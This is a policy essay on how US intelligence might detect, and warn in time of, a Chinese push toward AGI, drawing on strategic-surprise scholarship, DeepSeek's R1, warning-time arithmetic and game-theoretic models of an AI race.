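If Chinese leaders decided to pool the country's chips and researchers to build AGI, American officials would need to find out early enough to respond. They might fail to even if they had some of the evidence. A strategic surprise is an action or breakthrough by a rival that a state has not prepared for. Scholars have argued for more than sixty years about why states with good intelligence still suffer such surprises.

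### Why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of strategic surprise. Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, examined how Japan could surprise the United States on 7 December 1941 when American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She concluded that the evidence pointing to this attack, which she called signals, was lost among far more evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere, which she called noise.

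In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where each warship lay in Pearl Harbor. The request was a less obvious clue then than it seems now, because Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports and most of the evidence suggested that Japan would strike in South-East Asia, which it also did. On 27 November the US Navy warned its Pacific commanders to expect a Japanese attack within days, and named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. The army commander in Hawaii, who received a similar warning, worried mainly about sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that sentries could guard them, which made them easier to bomb.

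If Wohlstetter is right, collecting more evidence will not by itself prevent surprise, because it adds noise along with signals. Chinese laboratories, ministries and city governments publish thousands of papers, plans and announcements about AI. An analyst has to pick out the few that matter before a breakthrough, when they are much harder to recognize than they will be afterward.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the worst intelligence mistakes often come from the leaders who receive intelligence and seldom from the people who collect and analyse it. Israel watched Egyptian and Syrian forces gather before both countries attacked on 6 October 1973. But Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not fight until it had better aircraft and missiles, and Israel had called up reservists that spring for an attack that never came. Israel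 began full mobilisation only on the morning of the war.

Betts thought that the obvious remedy, always assuming the worst, would cost too much and could provoke the rival, and that leaders would learn to ignore constant warnings. He concluded that better procedures could make intelligence failures rarer but could not eliminate them.

In *Technological Surprise in War* (1987), the strategy and intelligence scholar Michael Handel described technological surprise as a temporary advantage over an opponent who does not know about a weapon or has no countermeasure ready. An opponent can therefore know that a weapon exists and still suffer from it. Handel also stressed that new weapons seldom win a war unless their owner has enough of them and knows how to use them. Britain first used tanks on the Somme in September 1916, when it had fewer than 50 available. They gained little ground, and Germany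 learned about them before Britain had hundreds.

A Chinese laboratory with a breakthrough would face a similar choice. It could release the model, which would earn money but reveal the breakthrough, or keep the model secret while it gathered enough chips to run many copies. Secrecy would preserve the surprise but give American analysts more time to notice.

Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), replied to the pessimists by studying attacks that governments had prevented as well as ones that succeeded. He found that prevention required a precise warning and leaders willing to act on it. General warnings that a rival was dangerous seldom led to action. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers suspected that "AF", the code name for Japan's next target, meant the island of Midway. They had Midway report by radio that it was short of fresh water, and soon read a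 Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed the codebreakers and had his aircraft carriers waiting.

Dahl's cases show that surprise is not inevitable, which corrects the impression left by studying only failures. His remedy is harder to apply to AI than to an attack like Midway, which had a specific place and date. He found that leaders ignore general warnings, such as "China may reach AGI within a few years." A more useful warning would be that a named laboratory had moved 200,000 chips to a single training run in the past month.

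### Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1

Planners can be surprised by an event itself or by how others react to it. Better evidence about the rival helps prevent the first kind of surprise but does little to prevent the second, which comes from planners misjudging their own public, press and investors.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It had announced its plan to launch a satellite in 1955, and in the summer of 1957 a Soviet magazine told amateur radio operators which frequencies to listen for. American intelligence agencies had judged in March 1957 that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit that year. The launch should have surprised few officials, but Sputnik's weight surprised some experts. At about 84 kilograms, it was more than eight times as heavy as the satellite the United States was preparing, which suggested a powerful rocket.

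President Eisenhower's administration was much less ready for the alarm that followed. Its National Security Council had predicted in 1955 that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige, but the government did little to prepare the public for coming second. Within a year of the launch, Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for scientific education. The launch also increased fears of a missile gap.

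DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model worked through problems in long chains of reasoning and matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier and kept its methods secret, while DeepSeek published both its method and the model. DeepSeek's speed surprised many specialists, but the company had started a price war in China with a cheap model in May 2024, previewed R1 in November, and published V3, the model R1 was built on, with a detailed technical report in December.

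Investors panicked on 27 January, a week after the release, and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Chinese capability had not changed since the 20th, but investors had noticed DeepSeek's app at the top of the download charts and a claim that the company had built its model for under $6 million. That figure came from the V3 report, which multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covered one training run and left out the earlier research, the failed experiments and the cost of owning the chips.

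*Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) is by William Hannas, Chang and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hannas is the lead analyst after a career reading Chinese open sources for the CIA. The three thought perhaps the most important lesson of DeepSeek's arrival was that neither Washington nor its allies had a dependable way to follow Chinese AI. They had reached this view before DeepSeek released R1, and they cite their own study from January 2021, four years earlier. DeepSeek's arrival does support their view, but mainly as an example of a failure of attention, since DeepSeek had published nearly everything an analyst needed.

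Hannas and colleagues also took DeepSeek's success as confirmation that the two countries are in a race to AGI, but this does not follow. R1 showed what a Chinese company could do, and DeepSeek's interest in AGI was already public, but neither is evidence of what the Chinese government plans.

### Four routes to an unexpected breakthrough

China could surprise the United States with a hidden training run, a more efficient algorithm, a stolen or copied model, or a different kind of AI. Each route would leave its own traces. The traces that analysts choose in advance to look for are called indicators, but every indicator can also appear for innocent reasons.

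| Route | Indicators | Likely false alarms | How China could conceal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training run | New power lines and cooling plant; chips collected at one site; a laboratory cutting back its public services | A data centre built for customers; servers overloaded by a popular product | Use data centres that already serve customers; rent chips abroad through other companies |
| Cheaper algorithm | Strong results from a small model; very low prices; leading researchers who stop publishing | Subsidised prices; training towards known tests; ordinary commercial secrecy | Tell only a few researchers; release weaker models than the best one |
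| Theft or copying | Break-ins at American laboratories; many accounts sending similar questions; a jump in ability without more compute | Two laboratories finding the same method; a model that learned another's phrases from the web | Keep a stolen model for internal use; spread the questions over thousands of accounts |
| Different research path | Robots that learn new tasks from little data; chips and senior researchers moving into the field | Fashionable terms in plans and papers; staged demonstrations | Present the work as factory or city-management software |

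A hidden training run is the easiest of these to detect because it needs so much electricity. In the earlier example, 200,000 chips needed 723 days to train a model, and they would draw about 280 megawatts with cooling. A government could hide 50,000 chips drawing 70 megawatts more easily, but the same run would take almost eight years. A million chips would finish in 145 days but draw 1.4 gigawatts, which would be harder to hide.

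The best place to hide a secret AI project would be a data centre that everyone already knows about. If a company moved its chips from serving customers to the project, the buildings and power lines would look the same, and the best clue might be slower or more expensive services. But these changes can have other causes. In February 2025, for example, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers because it was short of servers, and the popularity of its R1 model explains the shortage well enough.

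A more efficient algorithm leaves no such traces, but a rival's decision to stop publishing research is sometimes a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but the change was telling because fission research had been open until then. It would be weaker evidence in AI, where a laboratory may stop publishing just because it has competitors, as several American ones have done.

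Theft would leave the least time for warning. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, would take up 2.8 terabytes. A connection carrying one gigabit a second could copy it in just over six hours. The victim's own security staff are best placed to notice the theft, and they would have to stop it while it was happening. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Congress has told the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. By itself, a stolen copy would only bring China level with the original. To get ahead, a Chinese laboratory would have to improve the copy faster than the Americans improved the original.

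### The different path in Wuhan

Three CSET studies from 2025 argue that American observers could miss a Chinese breakthrough because they are watching the wrong kind of AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects doubts from leading Chinese scientists about whether models trained on text can lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared China's language models to climbing Everest when the goal was to reach the moon. Others work on brain-inspired AI, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who builds networks whose artificial neurons send timed pulses, as real ones do.

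Zhu favours embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world or in a simulation of it. He wants a system that can handle tasks nobody defined in advance and set some tasks for itself. Built-in values, rather than a huge store of text, would guide what it explores. Researchers at CSET think the Chinese government may like this approach partly because the values could be the Communist Party's.

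Wuhan is the test site. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry and science. The next year Peking University helped set up a second institute there, with Zhu as its chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that its developers say contains millions of simulated people. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services so that officials can try out policies and monitor the movement of crowds. The developers expect the AI to become more general as it learns from the city. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it shows promise.

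The study's figures suggest that Wuhan was not hiding a frontier training run. In September 2024 the city's AI computing centre had 400 petaflops of capacity, equal to 400 of the chips in the earlier example. All of Wuhan's computing centres together were projected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, equal to 30,000 chips, while American companies build single clusters of 100,000 or more. Zhu could answer that his approach, which he describes as "small data, big tasks", needs less compute. If so, counting chips would not reveal his progress either.

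The evidence that Chinese scientists are turning away from language models is weaker than it looks. CSET reviewed 63 papers and highlighted 24 that address the models' weaknesses, but several of these are ordinary attempts to improve language models, such as more efficient ways to adapt them to new tasks. Tang Jie told interviewers that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", yet his company, Z.ai, competes mainly by building language models. The critique of language models also relied on their poor reasoning, which has improved greatly since CSET's report and DeepSeek's R1 came out in the same month.

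Official support for embodied AI is easier to document. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen plans, conferences and new centres between 2023 and 2025. Beijing's city government wants some 10,000 embodied robots in use by 2027, and Shanghai's robotics centre aimed to collect 10 million records of physical actions by the end of 2025. *Embodied AI* (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025) reports that provinces are paying for AI that learns from factory workers, and says success could in theory help put China ahead in the race to AGI.

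These targets would be poor indicators of a breakthrough because a city could meet all of them with machines that only sort parcels. Paper counts are also poor indicators. The twelve institutions that published most on embodied AI in CSET's search had about 200 papers between them in nearly four years, and a rise in the total may only mean that more authors use the term. CSET links a brief rise in early 2023 to new centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but by its own timeline the Beijing centre opened that November.

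Hannas and colleagues warn that embodiment will not lead automatically to AGI, and that it is hard to tell how well Chinese developers have transferred abilities from simulation to the real world. If outsiders saw a Chinese robot learn many unfamiliar tasks in a real building after little training, that would therefore be much stronger evidence than another action plan. China's national standards library has published a guide that grades embodied systems by stage, with AGI as the last one. Analysts could use these stages, provided they did the grading themselves.

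### Whether a warning would come in time

A warning is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. The condition is

detection time + decision time + response time ≤ breakout time

The three periods run one after another, starting on the day the rival decides to try. Detection time lasts until American analysts recognise the attempt, decision time until leaders choose what to do, and response time until their measures take effect. Suppose China needs 12 months to reach some dangerous level of AI.

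| | Detection | Decision | Response | Total | Breakout time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response | 4 months | 3 months | 18 months | 25 months | 12 months | No |
| Fast response | 4 months | 3 months | 4 months | 11 months | 12 months | Yes |

Better intelligence could not make the slow response succeed. Even if analysts detected the attempt on its first day and leaders decided at once, the response would still take 18 months, which is six months too long. The only solution is to respond faster, for example by keeping spare capacity ready. The fast response succeeds with one month to spare, so it would fail if a more efficient algorithm cut China's breakout time to 10 months. Such an algorithm might also make the attempt harder to detect.

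Leaders could gain confidence by waiting for more evidence, but this takes time. Suppose they watch 1,000 rivals for a year each, and 50 make a real attempt. An indicator that appears in 90% of real attempts and 10% of other cases would catch 45 attempts and raise 95 false alarms, so only about a third of the alarms would be real. If leaders waited for a second, independent indicator that was equally good, about 80% of the alarms would be real, and they would still catch about 40 of the 50 attempts.

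But if the second indicator took three more months to appear, the total for the fast response would rise from 11 months to 14, which would be too late. Leaders can avoid part of this dilemma by taking cheap, reversible steps at the first indicator and saving expensive ones for the second. Betts's point about false alarms also applies here. Leaders who have reacted to two false alarms will probably be slower to act on a third alarm, which may be real.

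Deciding may also take longer than three months if officials have never agreed on what they are looking for. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to advise the US government the day after someone developed an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Officials could settle some of this disagreement in advance by choosing the level of AI capability that would trigger a decision.

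### How much a lead would matter

The right-hand side of the condition assumes that the harm begins as soon as China reaches the stated level, but it may begin later or not at all. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into economic and military power. If that took China another six months in the example, the United States would have 18 months instead of 12. Even then, the slow response would come seven months too late.

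Experts disagree about how long a lead would last. RAND contrasts two views. In one, rivals invest, imitate and catch up, and only their speed is in doubt. In the other, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could make the leader's advantage permanent, perhaps because the leader's AI keeps improving itself. In Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the answer depends on whether progress leads to superintelligence and on how easily others can copy it. If progress does lead to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive.

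Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks they are uncertain and easy to overstate. Handel's history of new weapons supports him. Anthropic, however, argues that American policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and that such a lead would be enormously valuable. The company may be right, but it would profit from the policies it recommends, which include stopping Chinese developers from copying American models.

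These disagreements affect how much risk leaders would take to stop China. Stokes advises the government to track the inputs to AGI and set thresholds in advance. He also thinks China could get close to AGI first through a surprise breakthrough, and cites its progress in embodied AI. In that case he wants the United States to consider stealing the technology, sabotaging it with cyber attacks or even bombing the data centres before China finishes, and he wants agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such action. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing data centres for what they might do would be "the height of recklessness", because it could start a war between nuclear powers.

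The false-alarm arithmetic supports Hartung. A president who ordered a strike based on one indicator of the quality described above would be acting on a false alarm about two times in three, and even with two indicators about one time in five. An adviser who recommends such extreme measures should also have to show that the lead they would prevent would probably last. Neither RAND's two views nor Weisiger's argument shows that.

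### Who is supposed to be watching

In section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services. Among other duties, it must assess where adversaries are going with AI, including "any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence". Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

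The committee has been given the right question but has little means of answering it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. By 30 June they had found no public sign that the committee existed, although the Pentagon did not have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had written to the Secretary of Defense in March to ask for a briefing on the plans.

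The law requires a meeting only every three months, so a warning that arrived just after one meeting could go undiscussed until the next, using up all the decision time in the example. The law also does not define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* borrowed a definition from IBM when it described the bill. The committee will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it.

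In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed that the Pentagon's chief AI officer set up a group of analysts to continuously monitor the progress of China and other adversaries. The group would receive secret reports from the intelligence agencies, keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes, people and suppliers, and produce an assessment at least once a year. The Pentagon would also have to define several tiers of AGI and rehearse its response to a crisis. It is unclear whether the House of Representatives adopted the amendment.

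Under Harrigan's text, the analysts would follow AGI and advanced AI "for military and intelligence applications". A narrow reading of that phrase could leave out DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, even though the Chinese organisations that talk most about AGI are companies selling chatbots and software. An annual assessment could also arrive after a 12-month breakout was over, so the continuous monitoring would matter much more than the yearly report.

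The government's model evaluators have more practical experience. In June 2025, the Commerce Department made CAISI responsible for assessing adversaries' AI systems. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 within weeks of the model's release. But it cannot test secret models, and it would lose most of its access to released models if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. A separate Pentagon team, created by section 1533 of the same act, will assess only the models that the Pentagon itself uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, another section bans the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models, although the Secretary of Defense can waive the ban for research and evaluation.

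None of these bodies is charged with reading everything China publishes about AI, which Hannas and colleagues at CSET think is the most important job. They complain that American knowledge of Chinese AI comes from a few analysts who read Chinese and from occasional visits. They want a large monitoring centre, perhaps shared with allies and modelled on China's own system for collecting foreign research. Such a centre might have drawn attention to DeepSeek in 2024, but it would also collect a lot of noise, since Wuhan alone claims more than 1,000 companies that use AI. Hannas and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want the centre to test Chinese claims as well as collect them, which would require engineers who can rerun experiments as well as linguists.

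## How preparing for the worst can start the race it fears

Chinese planners can also watch American data centres, budgets and speeches for signs of a race to AGI. If they follow the same rule as the Americans, they will discount American assurances and look at how many chips the US has. By Colin Kahl's figures, US firms control about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese companies, so a Chinese planner who looked only at capabilities would have more reason for alarm than an American one.

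### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz gave the name "security dilemma" to what can happen when two such planners face each other:

1. States have no authority above them to protect them, so they arm to protect themselves.
2. A neighbour cannot be sure that the weapons are only for protection, so it prepares for the worst and arms too.
3. The first state is now less safe than when it began, and it takes the neighbour's weapons as evidence of hostility.
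4. It arms further, and the neighbour responds again.

Neither state has to lie or want a war for this to happen.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Fortifications, for example, protect a state without threatening anyone. If defence is easier, two rivals can both feel safe with similar forces. The dilemma is worst when defensive weapons look like offensive ones and the attacker has the advantage, because each state then fears that waiting will be fatal. In 1909 Britain considered its navy defensive, since an island that imported much of its food could starve without one. But the same ships could also blockade Germany, as they did from 1914.

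Defensive and offensive preparations are very hard to tell apart in AI. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software so engineers can fix them can also find flaws in a rival's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of it are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

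It is less clear whether AI favours the attacker. Some analysts fear that AI could design biological weapons or find the submarines and mobile missiles that a country relies on to deter a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them.

In a race to AGI, the equivalent of an attacker's advantage is a lead that lets the winner dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt a small lead would be enough. They suggest a country whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one just behind it. The country behind could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They admit their argument is not conclusive, because self-improving AI could quickly open a large gap. But progress that fast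 would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no government would have the advantage.

A government that believes the winner will take everything has the same reason to race whether or not it is right. American officials who say the first country to build AGI will dominate the world may therefore make the dilemma worse even if they are mistaken.

### What American estimates left out

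During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies rarely considered how the Soviet Union might react to American policy. Garthoff writes that they treated Soviet intentions and forces as fixed facts to be discovered. They seldom recognised that Soviet programmes might partly be responses to American ones, or that their own estimates could change the Soviet threat by affecting American policy. He thinks one reason was their habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive. They could not say plainly that Soviet leaders had security fears of their own until the late 1950s and early 1960s.

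The estimators believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the country to buy too much insurance. The comparison is misleading because building extra missiles may lead a rival to build more, whereas fire insurance does not normally make a fire more likely.

The missile gap may be an example. In the early 1960s, partly out of fear of Soviet missiles that did not exist, the United States began building a force of about 1,000 ICBMs. The Soviet Union then built more than that. It may have been reacting to the American buildup, but the timing alone does not prove it. Soviet leaders also had to withdraw their missiles from Cuba in 1962, and they kept adding ICBMs for years after the American force stopped growing in 1967.

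### Racing as a two-player game

Suppose the United States and China each decide once whether to race, without seeing the other's decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the outcomes in a series of payoff matrices. The first three columns below come from their paper, and the last makes one further change. Only the ranking of the numbers within each column matters, since nobody can measure these payoffs.

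| Outcome for a country | View of those who favour racing | Greater dangers | Greater dangers, smaller prize | Danger to a lone racer too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Those who favour racing think a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. An American planner with these payoffs would have no use for evidence about China's intentions, because racing would be the best choice either way.

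Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for both sides racing from 2 to 1. They argue that a race would raise the risk of several catastrophes, including a war to stop the leader, and would leave less time for safety research. After this change, racing is still the best choice whatever the rival does. They next lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning might not bring domination, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

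That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back but is still better if the rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race. The last column breaks the tie by making racing alone worse than neither country racing. Their own argument supports this change, since a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, but these matrices count the added danger only when both race.

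With the payoffs in the last column, a country should race only if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts but go hungry if one runs off after a hare.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will, because human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race is likely enough to end in extinction, the payoff is lower when both race than when only the rival does, so a country should hold back even if its rival is racing. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, or that Chinese domination would be nearly as bad, would keep the order of payoffs in the table. Much of the argument over racing is about which of these outcomes is worse.

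Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, describe three dangers of a race:

- **Losing.** At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States.
- **War.** Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, misjudge the balance of power, or attack a rival before it gets too far ahead. The paper thinks such an attack unlikely for now, because leaders tend to see superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. It would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.
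- **Loss of control.** Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so the least careful developer may finish first.

In earlier arms races, the winner was at least safe from its own weapons. But if people lose control of a superintelligence, the country that built it suffers along with everyone else.

### How doubt becomes a reason to race

In a stag hunt, two countries may race even though both would prefer that neither did, because neither can be sure of the other. With the payoffs in the last column, a country should race once it puts the chance of its rival racing above 50%. The threshold depends on how bad it would be to hold back while the rival raced:

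threshold = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is how much better off a side is when neither races than when it races alone, and *b* is how much better off it is when both race than when only its rival does. In the last column both are 1, which gives 50%. Suppose being left behind would be a disaster, worth −9 instead of 0. Then *b* is 10, and the threshold falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Now suppose both governments have this 9% threshold and neither plans to race. China puts the chance of an American race at 5%, so it holds back. The United States then builds a huge research cluster as a precaution. Chinese analysts cannot tell a precaution from a race, so they raise their estimate to 20% and their government starts racing. American analysts detect this and conclude that the precaution was wise.

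Worst-case planning makes a race more likely, because a planner who assumes the rival will race in effect sets the chance of that at 100%, above any threshold for racing in response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. They do not think a race has begun, because governments still invest relatively little in frontier AI, researchers move freely between countries, and many frontier models are open-weight.

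Evidence about a rival's intentions can prevent such a race. In an earlier example, seeing a rival commit most of its chips to existing products lowered the estimated chance of a race from 30% to 7%. With a threshold of 9%, that would change the decision.

### The case that China would race anyway

If a country holds back, its rival may take advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", it would have a clear path to being competitive. He considered a close race the most dangerous, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to make its AI safe.

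Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China doesn't attack before the United States finishes, Washington can then impose its terms without unacceptable losses, and the American government uses its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Aschenbrenner is probably right that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. But if the United States speeds up to widen its lead, China may respond by moving faster to catch up.

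Some forms of restraint would give a rival very little advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the American lead so little "that even the sign is uncertain". The argument covers only safety rules, so it does not show that the United States could safely slow its research by a year.

China may also have its own reasons to race. The heads of DeepSeek and Moonshot want AGI whatever Washington does, and the state could back them for the sake of growth or prestige. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the Soviet Union had likewise kept building weapons both when the United States built and when it cut back.

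The size of China's response matters even if racing is the best reply to either Chinese choice. Suppose China can see what the United States does before it decides, and there is a 10% chance that China races if the United States holds back. If the payoffs in the "Greater dangers" column are treated as real quantities, holding back is worth 2.7 to the United States on average. Racing would be worth 2.5 if it raised the chance of a Chinese race to 50%, but 3.4 if it raised the chance to only 20%. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back only if racing would raise the chance of a Chinese race by more than 33 percentage points.

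Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a rival is "substantially less likely" to race if one's own country does not. They give good reasons to expect some effect but do not measure it.

China has clearly responded to American moves in trade. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by putting export controls on rare earths, which many electronic products need. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the United States later relaxed some chip controls and China suspended its mineral controls until November 2026. But a government can impose or lift an export control within days, while an AGI programme takes years.

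The evidence on AGI is much thinner. In November 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and in July 2025 the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. China did not visibly respond with a crash programme, and in its Five-Year Plan of March 2026 it promised only to "explore" paths to AGI. This counts against the idea that American talk of a race is enough to start one. However, the US government did not set up such a programme either, and Rendall and colleagues cite the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that the US has not consistently raced. Nobody has therefore seen yet how China would respond to a full American effort.

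China may react more to American technology than to American policy. The Politburo's 2023 call for AGI (or for general-purpose AI, as sceptics read it) came a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If China does react this way, a much better model from an American company could alarm Beijing even if the US government had given up racing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that comes close, using covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. A government doesn't have to judge a rival's intentions to make this threat, because the threat depends on what the rival's project could soon do. But a government that misjudged a rival's progress could start a war by mistake.

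### What Trump and Xi said about guardrails

The two governments could slow the spiral if each gave the other good reason to think it wasn't racing. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their public positions on AI did not change consistently in one direction.

After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said he and Xi had discussed working together on AI guardrails. When reporters asked what kind, he answered "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the trade board the two agreed on seems not to cover AI and advanced chips.

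On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards and human control during the same visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later the two governments announced a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November.

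Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

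The most specific claim came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower and could let AI choose targets in smaller operations. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

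A planner can learn little from these statements about whether a government is racing to build AGI. A racing government could promise undefined guardrails without slowing down. It could also promise to keep humans in charge of military operations, because that restricts how armed forces use AI, not how fast laboratories develop it. Xi has been more consistent than Trump, but repeating a statement is almost as easy as making it once. The incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but a racing government would want one too, so agreeing to it is not evidence of restraint.

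The two governments' actions were more informative than the talk of guardrails. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A Chinese planner would probably give both more weight than the talk. Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200 chips while it tried to build its own. This fits China's import limits on the chip, which it did not adopt to reassure Washington.

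Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share research on AI safety, both to make everyone's AI safer and to signal that they want to cooperate. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would be worthwhile but would be a weak signal of cooperation, because even a government trying to win the race would benefit if its rival could control the AI it built.

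A stronger signal would be to let foreign inspectors check how the largest data centres use their chips. Inspections would cost a government some commercial and military secrets even if it was not racing, but a government that was racing would risk exposing the whole project. Neither the US nor China is known to have offered this. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

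## Surge capacity and mobilization plans

Even with good warning of a Chinese push for AGI, the United States could respond too late if it had to start from nothing. Building everything it might need in advance would be expensive and might provoke that push. With surge capacity, a government pays now for the ability to expand quickly later. This shortens response time, the part of the warning problem that better intelligence cannot fix. Grey took this approach in 1909, when Britain enlarged its capacity to make gun mountings and put off ordering half the ships.

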